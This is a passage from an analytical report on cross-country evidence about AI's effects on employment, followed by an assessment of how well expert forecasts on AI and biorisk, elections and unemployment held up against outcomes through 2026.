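If AI caused the American gap, similar gaps should appear in other countries where many people use it. Norway is a good test because a Microsoft report ranks it third in the world for AI use. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) used records of every private-sector employee there aged 21 to 60, up to February 2026. Since October 2022, employment had grown by 0.1% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.3% in the least exposed fifth. The margin of error on the difference is nearly 5 percentage points either way, so the study rules out a very large effect on the whole workforce but not a moderate one.

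Some occupations followed much the same pattern as in the United States. The number of young software developers fell by about 18% relative to the population of that age. The number of young customer service workers fell less, and the number of young electricians held steady. But across all occupations, Hernæs and Kostøl found that workers aged 21 to 30 in the most exposed fifth had not fallen behind. Software is an obvious example for people who expect AI to destroy jobs, and examples like it can make a problem look more general than it is.

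The result changed under the American study's design, which was limited to workers aged 22 to 25 with full-time jobs in a fixed set of firms. The most and least exposed groups moved together until spring 2025, then the most exposed fell behind. By February 2026 the gap had reached about 30%, larger than in the American study.

This could be an early sign of the same problem, but employment trends in Norwegian occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT. Hernæs and Kostøl calculated that if divergence unrelated to AI had continued on the same scale, AI's effect on the wider group, aged 21 to 30, could have been anything from a 38% fall in relative employment to a 74% rise.

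The Norwegian gap appeared late, which may help explain why studies disagree. NTNU's *AI is not displacing young job seekers* describes another analysis of Norwegian records that also covered workers aged 22 to 25. In that analysis, Facius and Iacono found a slight decline that was not statistically significant. Their data ended in March 2025, just before the gap appeared in the other study.

The best evidence against AI as the main cause comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard recorded who was using chatbots instead of inferring it from people's occupations. Hernæs and Kostøl report that the study combined official records with two surveys of about 25,000 people and ruled out effects on earnings or employment larger than 2%. Employment of young people in exposed occupations has also fallen in Denmark, much as it has in the United States. But the fall was not linked to whether workplaces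 had adopted chatbots, which suggests something else was causing it.

Swedish researchers found a gap like the American one, but smaller. In the most exposed quarter of occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen 5.5% by the first half of 2025, while employment of the oldest workers had risen 1.3%. The researchers attributed much of the decline to higher interest rates, which the American study had found unimportant.

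Australian employment records show a weak effect across all ages and little sign of harm to young workers. *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), a report from the country's employment department (DEWR), found that employment grew by 5.6% in the most exposed fifth of occupations between November 2022 and February 2026, compared with 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. Employment in the most exposed fifth was therefore 3.6% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed. Employment of people aged 20 to 24 grew slightly faster than that of people aged 25 and over.

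Many of the exposed Australian occupations are clerical and were already declining, so the department also compared each occupation with its own earlier trend. An occupation one standard deviation above average in exposure had about 2% fewer workers than that trend implied. The estimate depends heavily on which years define the trend. It was no longer statistically significant when the department left the pandemic out of the earlier period, or when it used either of two other measures of exposure.

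Differences in method could explain much of this variation. If AI cut employment by 20% among people aged 22 to 25, and they made up a third of an occupation's workers aged 21 to 30, employment in the wider group would fall by only about 7%. Samples limited to a fixed set of firms also leave out jobs at new companies, which are included in the main Norwegian figures.

National institutions might also matter. Strong job protection makes it harder to dismiss workers, so firms may respond by cutting hiring first, and Norway's negotiated wage floors make it harder to lower pay instead. But results differed across the Nordic countries even though their institutions are similar, so institutions can't be the whole explanation. The results may have differed because the countries' economies were recovering from the pandemic in different ways.

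### Missing office jobs

Some estimates compare employment with its own past trend instead of comparing occupations. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Its main finding, as described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), is that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019.

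The figure has two parts. The first is a recorded fall of about 700,000 in white-collar employment since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 are jobs that never existed, and counting them as missing assumes that white-collar employment should have kept growing.

A small change to the assumed trend would eliminate the whole shortfall. If the assumed growth rate were about 0.65 percentage points a year lower, the projection for the seven years since 2019 would reach 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million. Retirements or slower population growth could explain some of that difference, independently of AI.

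The count of 700,000 may partly reflect the end of a hiring boom, because the comparison starts in April 2023, after companies had hired unusually fast during the pandemic. The researchers mention this and higher interest rates as other possible causes.

Like the payroll study, their report found that the people missing from these jobs were mostly never hired. It also found that in industries where AI is widespread, the share of job adverts aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average, while the share in the wider economy barely changed. But that average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022. Adverts are also an imperfect measure of hiring, particularly if AI makes them so easy to write that firms post jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

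### Call centres

Customer service is one of the occupations most exposed to AI, and many call centres are in countries where they offer a rare route into office work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that global call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show employment lower than a year earlier.

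This finding depends less on an assumed trend than the 1.5 million figure does, because employment has actually fallen. Estimating AI's share of the fall still requires a guess about what would have happened without AI. If call-centre employment would otherwise have kept growing by 2% a year, it is now about 10% lower than it would have been. If growth was going to stop anyway because customers prefer apps and websites to phone calls, the part due to AI could be much smaller than 5.3%.

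The Philippines, one of the industry's main locations, has not followed the global decline. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, cites industry association figures showing that the number of full-time employees rose to 1.68 million, though the association has an interest in reassuring clients and politicians. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, reports that the sector's export revenue is still rising but its employment growth is slowing. This could mean that each worker is handling more business, but higher prices could have the same effect.

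AI may even be helping the Philippines win jobs from other countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labour becomes easier to trade across borders when language is less of an obstacle. An earlier translation tool on eBay, for instance, increased international exports by 17.5%. If AI makes it easier for an American company to move its helpline to Manila, call centre employment can grow there while it shrinks worldwide. Growth in one country is therefore weak evidence that AI isn't reducing call centre work overall.

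Job losses in a single country are also weak evidence of AI's effect on employment. Employment in Jamaica's outsourcing sector fell by a third in two years, to about 40,000, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). The head of the industry's association blamed low productivity, a shortage of suitable workers and Hurricane Melissa, which struck in October 2025. He may be right about the hurricane, but an industry leader trying to attract foreign clients has little reason to tell them that software could do the work. Records showing which clients left, and whether they switched to chatbots or moved the work to another country, would be more useful than either side's opinion.

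### What would show that AI is the cause

Exposure scores don't show whether a particular employer uses AI. A better test would compare firms that adopt AI with similar firms that don't, to see whether the adopters begin to hire fewer young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't do this with the payroll data because ADP removed the firms' identities.

They did make a rougher comparison between American states. In the states that use Claude most, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19%, and the decline was smallest in the states that use it least. This pattern fits AI causing the decline, but it fits the reversal of pandemic hiring almost as well, because states with many technology companies probably use more AI and also had more pandemic hiring to reverse.

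Comparisons between individual firms have a similar problem, because firms choose whether to adopt AI. A fast-growing firm may buy it because it can't recruit quickly enough, which would make AI appear to increase employment, while a struggling firm may buy it as part of a plan to cut costs, which would make AI appear to reduce employment. Researchers can check whether adopters and non-adopters were hiring at the same rate before adoption, but not whether they would have continued to do so without AI.

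It is also hard to tell which companies have adopted AI. Staff at a company with no AI contract may use ChatGPT on their phones, and some companies may pay for hundreds of licences that nobody uses. Others may stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work next year. They would count as non-adopters, even though AI had already affected their hiring.

Competition between firms can even reverse the result, making AI seem to protect jobs when it has eliminated them. For example, two firms might start with 100 employees each. One adopts AI, cuts its prices and takes customers from the other. It keeps all 100 employees, while its rival shrinks to 80. The adopter now employs 25% more people than its rival, although AI has eliminated 20 of the original 200 jobs.

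These problems also limit what the Danish study can show. It is good evidence that using a chatbot has not caused the average user to lose a job or much pay. But someone who was never hired can't appear in a survey as a worker who uses AI, and the losses in the American data fall mainly on such people. The Danish comparison of workplaces comes closer to measuring hiring, but it would still miss jobs lost at firms whose rivals had adopted AI.

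Random assignment would solve the problem of firms choosing for themselves whether to use AI. A large employer that plans to introduce AI in all its offices could draw lots to decide which offices get it first, then compare how many beginners each office hires over the following year or two. To measure the effects on competitors as well, researchers would need to randomise whole local labour markets, for example by subsidising AI tools for businesses in some towns before others. They would also need monthly records of everyone's age, occupation and employer, including people at new firms. Norway already collects most of this, with a delay of about three months.

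## What experts predicted and what happened

Employment records and election results show only what has happened, so governments depend largely on expert opinion to judge what might happen next or how likely a rare event such as a pandemic is.

A survey can quickly show what hundreds of influential people are worried about. But respondents seldom have to give a probability or a date, so nobody can check later whether they were right. In structured forecasting, participants give both, and the organisers can score the answers once the date has passed. These studies often include superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. Expert panels review and summarise published research. They are good at sorting strong evidence from weak, but they work slowly and rarely give numerical estimates.

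### The verdicts of the International AI Safety Report

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 International AI Safety Report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations commented on a draft. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Bengio and colleagues reached these conclusions:

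| Subject | Conclusion | How strong they judged the evidence to be |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | AI can give detailed, relevant help, but its effect on the overall risk is very uncertain | Mixed; larger studies needed |
| Influence and manipulation | AI changes beliefs in experiments at least as well as non-expert humans do; real-world use is documented but not yet widespread | Many experiments, but little systematic evidence from outside them |
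| Fraud and other crime | Serious cases are well documented | No reliable figures on how common or severe they are |
| Companion chatbots and mental health | A small share of users show more loneliness and less social contact | Early and mixed; no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem |
| Jobs | No effect on total employment, but signs of falling demand for beginners in some exposed occupations | Mixed; few data on which workers use AI |

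Some of these verdicts were soon out of date. The most favourable evidence that Bengio and colleagues cited on biological uplift came from Anthropic's own testing. They also mentioned an industry-funded trial by Active Site, which had no results yet and later found no significant benefit on its main measure. On persuasion, the comparison with non-experts no longer held by June, when AI beat elite debaters. The verdict on jobs still fits the American payroll data to June 2026.

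### Forecasts about biology

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 superforecasters, how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also asked how the answer would change if AI reached certain abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary from the organisation behind the study, gives the experts' median answers:

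| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

A yearly risk of 0.3% means one such epidemic about every 330 years, and 1.5% means one about every 67 years. The experts thought safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI added in the influenza scenario. But those safeguards included keeping the most advanced models proprietary, and some developers still release capable models for anyone to download.

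Most survey participants expected AI to match the best virology team only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

By the experts' reasoning, the yearly risk should then have been about 1.5%. But the Forecasting Research Institute questioned a different group of 77 forecasters later in 2025, and their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The question they answered was slightly broader, because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two groups may have disagreed, or forecasters may have considered the test less important once AI had passed it.

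Forecasts in the second group also varied widely around the median. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Events in 2028 are unlikely to show who was right, because a 0.3% risk means a 99.7% chance of no such outbreak that year, and a 1.5% risk still means a 98.5% chance of none. The question also covered accidental releases, so even an outbreak might have nothing to do with AI.

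The same 77 people forecast the outcome of Active Site's trial, which could be checked within months. The median forecasts for how many beginners would complete all three core tasks were:

| Forecasters | With the internet alone | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

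The superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate and the virologists' the least, although the groups were small enough that chance could explain the order. The virologists' main mistake was to greatly overestimate how many beginners would succeed without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is to learn.

The trial is better evidence that beginners struggle than that AI doesn't help them. Only four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast success rate of 27%. But the superforecasters expected AI to roughly double the success rate, and the trial was too small to rule that out.

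Three months after the first survey, the institute told the forecasters the result and questioned 65 of them again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the result, so some may have changed theirs only to fit in.

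The forecasters now expected 7% of beginners with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. These figures may be too low, because newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the trial's participants back. If half the beginners in a repeat succeeded, they would put the risk of an outbreak at 1.3%.

### Warnings about elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years, based on a September 2023 survey of more than 1,400 experts, policymakers and business leaders (World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024)). The Forum warned that, with almost three billion people due to vote, false information might "radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies" and trigger civil unrest, and that AI was magnifying the danger (World Economic Forum's *These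 are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024)).

Calvet-Bademunt quotes Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, who compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote. Simon and Altay quote another prediction, of "tech-enabled Armageddon".

The two years are over, and nobody has shown that AI decided an election in that time. Calvet-Bademunt reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results in countries including Britain and France. One of the best-known incidents, a series of robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting, reached at most 20,000 voters.

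However, the Forum's ranking measured how severe people thought a risk was, so it was not really a forecast, and a warning that something "may" happen is compatible with any outcome. The ranking also covered false information from every source, not just AI. The same respondents ranked a separate entry, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", only 29th over two years but sixth over ten. So Simon and Altay go too far when they cite the rankings as showing that business and political leaders expected severe harm from AI within two years.

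*These are the top 10 risks in 2026* (Elsner, 2026) reports almost the same pattern in the latest survey, in which AI ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten. Two years after the 2024 survey, respondents still expected the worst of AI's effects to come later. The ten-year outlook from 2024 runs until 2034, so it is too early to tell whether this pattern is a sign of fears that never come true.

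Warnings can also lead people to prevent the predicted harm. If platforms and AI companies took more precautions because of the alarm, the quiet elections of 2024 don't prove that the alarm was mistaken. But precautions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Simon and Altay argue that voters are hard to persuade and hard to reach, which would have been true without any warnings. They made this argument in 2023, before the elections, so they were not just explaining the result afterwards.

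When the feared effects did not appear in 2024, some people warned about the 2026 American midterms instead. The R Street Institute's *AI and Elections* acknowledged that AI's impact had been far smaller than feared, but suggested that its harms might fully emerge in 2026. A month before the midterms, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) noted that 2024 was supposed to have been the "first AI election", then warned about 2026. Campaigns did use far more AI-made material in 2026 than in 2024, but there is still no evidence that it changed a result.

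### Forecasts of unemployment

The most widely quoted warning about jobs came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In May 2025 he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise American unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In a January 2026 essay he stood by the warning about entry-level jobs. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives only the five-year deadline for the unemployment figure. It adds that OpenAI's Sam Altman has predicted that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but the prediction as quoted there has no date, so nobody can check whether it was right.

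Amodei's shortest deadline passed in May 2026 with no such rise. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, put unemployment at 4.2% in mid-2026. To reach 10% by his longest deadline, May 2030, unemployment would have to rise by about 1.5 percentage points a year, adding roughly ten million unemployed people in total. Employers have mostly cut back on hiring beginners, as he predicted, but young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen by about 11%, far less than half.

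Economists mostly expect smaller changes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 61% chance that AI would make at least moderate progress by 2030, such as being able to do coding tasks that take a person five days. Yet they expected the economy to stay close to existing trends. They pointed out that the productivity gains from electricity and computers took decades to appear, and that data centres and power plants take years to build. They also expected an ageing population and trade wars to offset some of the gains.

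The economists gave a 14% chance that AI would progress much faster and be able to run a company as well as a competent chief executive by 2030. In that case, they expected the share of Americans who have or are looking for a job to fall from 62.6% to 59.1% by 2030, and the unemployment rate to be about 6%, well below Amodei's range.

That contrast is partly an effect of what the two sides measured, since the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. If 59.1% of people were in the labour force and unemployment was still only 4.2%, then

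0.591 × (1 − 0.042) = 0.566,

so 56.6% of people would have a job. If unemployment rose to 10% and nobody left the labour force, the share would be

0.626 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.563, or 56.3%.

In the economists' fast scenario, employment therefore falls about as much as it would at the bottom of Amodei's range. But they attributed only about half of the longer-term decline to AI, and at 20% unemployment the share with a job would be just 50%. The disagreement is mainly over how likely such fast progress is and how soon employers would act on it.

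Shorter-term forecasts are just as divided. In Indeed's 2026 panel of economists, 52% thought AI would reduce employment at least slightly over the following year, 35% thought it would add jobs overall and 13% thought it would make no difference. The panel forecast unemployment of about 4.4% at the end of 2026. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) likewise found experts unsure how and where AI would affect jobs.

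### Whether capabilities come early and effects late

These forecasts can be compared only roughly, because some are probabilities and others are warnings:

| Who | When | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Altay | 2023 | Fears about AI and elections are overblown | Right so far about large effects; nobody can measure very small ones |
| World Economic Forum | January 2024 | False information may radically disrupt elections within two years | Date passed; no election known to have been decided by AI |
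| Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues | By early 2025 | AI will match the best virology team after 2030 | Happened by April 2025 |
| The same experts | By early 2025 | 0.3% chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 | Not yet due |
| Dario Amodei | May 2025 | Unemployment of 10% to 20% in one to five years | 4.2% in mid-2026; last date is May 2030 |
| 77 forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | 2025 | 27% of beginners with AI will complete the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% did |
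| 69 economists | October 2025 to February 2026 | Economy close to existing trends in 2030 | Not yet due |
| R Street Institute | Before the 2026 midterms | AI's harms to elections could fully emerge in 2026 | Far more AI adverts; no proof that they changed a result |
| Panel surveyed by Indeed Hiring Lab | Mid-2026 | Unemployment of about 4.4% at the end of 2026 | Due this month |

AI's abilities may arrive sooner than experts expect, and its effects on society later. People may expect the effects too early because they are impressed by a new ability and forget how many other steps have to follow before it causes harm.

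But only three of the settled cases offer a clear test: the virology test, the laboratory trial and the 2024 elections. If each had an even chance of fitting the pattern, all three would fit it one time in eight. Two of them are from the same field, and the laboratory trial measured how much AI helped volunteers, not an effect on society. People are also more likely to remember a dramatic warning that failed than a modest one that came true.

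Fraud is a counterexample to the idea that effects come late. The deepfake theft from Arup happened in early 2024, when the technology was much cruder than it is now. Effects may come late mainly where they depend on many people or big organisations changing their behaviour, which fraud does not.

Even if the pattern is real, the effects could still arrive late. According to Chicago Booth Review, a 1978 BBC programme about microprocessors featured driverless tractors and a warehouse that needed no staff. British unemployment more than doubled over the next few years, but economists mostly blame recession and the decline of heavy industry. A prediction that microchips would cause mass unemployment would have seemed right for a while, even though they were probably not the main cause.

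### What forecasters stand to gain

Amodei sells the technology that he says could put people out of work. His warning makes the product sound powerful, which may appeal to investors and to employers who want to cut costs. It also invites regulation and public anger, so it isn't simply an advertisement. Technology companies also have an interest in reassuring the public. Xinhua reported before the midterms that AI companies were spending millions of dollars lobbying to block unfavourable laws.

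The World Economic Forum produced its 2024 risk report with the insurer Zurich and Marsh McLennan, which sells insurance broking and risk advice. Researchers who study biological threats find it easier to raise money when people take those threats seriously. For example, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, which announced the trial's results, also advertised jobs and invited funders to support more studies. But those results made AI look less dangerous than experts had expected, which is a good reason to trust them.

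Sceptics have interests too. Simon and Altay had publicly dismissed the fears about elections before they assessed the evidence, so an election swung by AI would have embarrassed them. Calvet-Bademunt writes for The Future of Free Speech, which defends free expression and so has a reason to doubt harms that governments might use to justify restrictions. Economists who have seen many predictions of mass unemployment fail may be too slow to accept that one could be right.

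The fields are also small, so sources that agree may be less independent than they look. Luca Righetti worked on the biology forecasts, co-authored the Active Site trial and informally reviewed the International AI Safety Report. That report's industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, although the writing team had the final say.

Publishing forecasts before the results are known makes these interests matter less. One of the trial's researchers wrote for METR that the recorded predictions were a very useful reference point because they showed how far the result differed from what people had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to do the same for jobs by checking whether the economists or the AI experts more accurately predicted the American economy of 2030.
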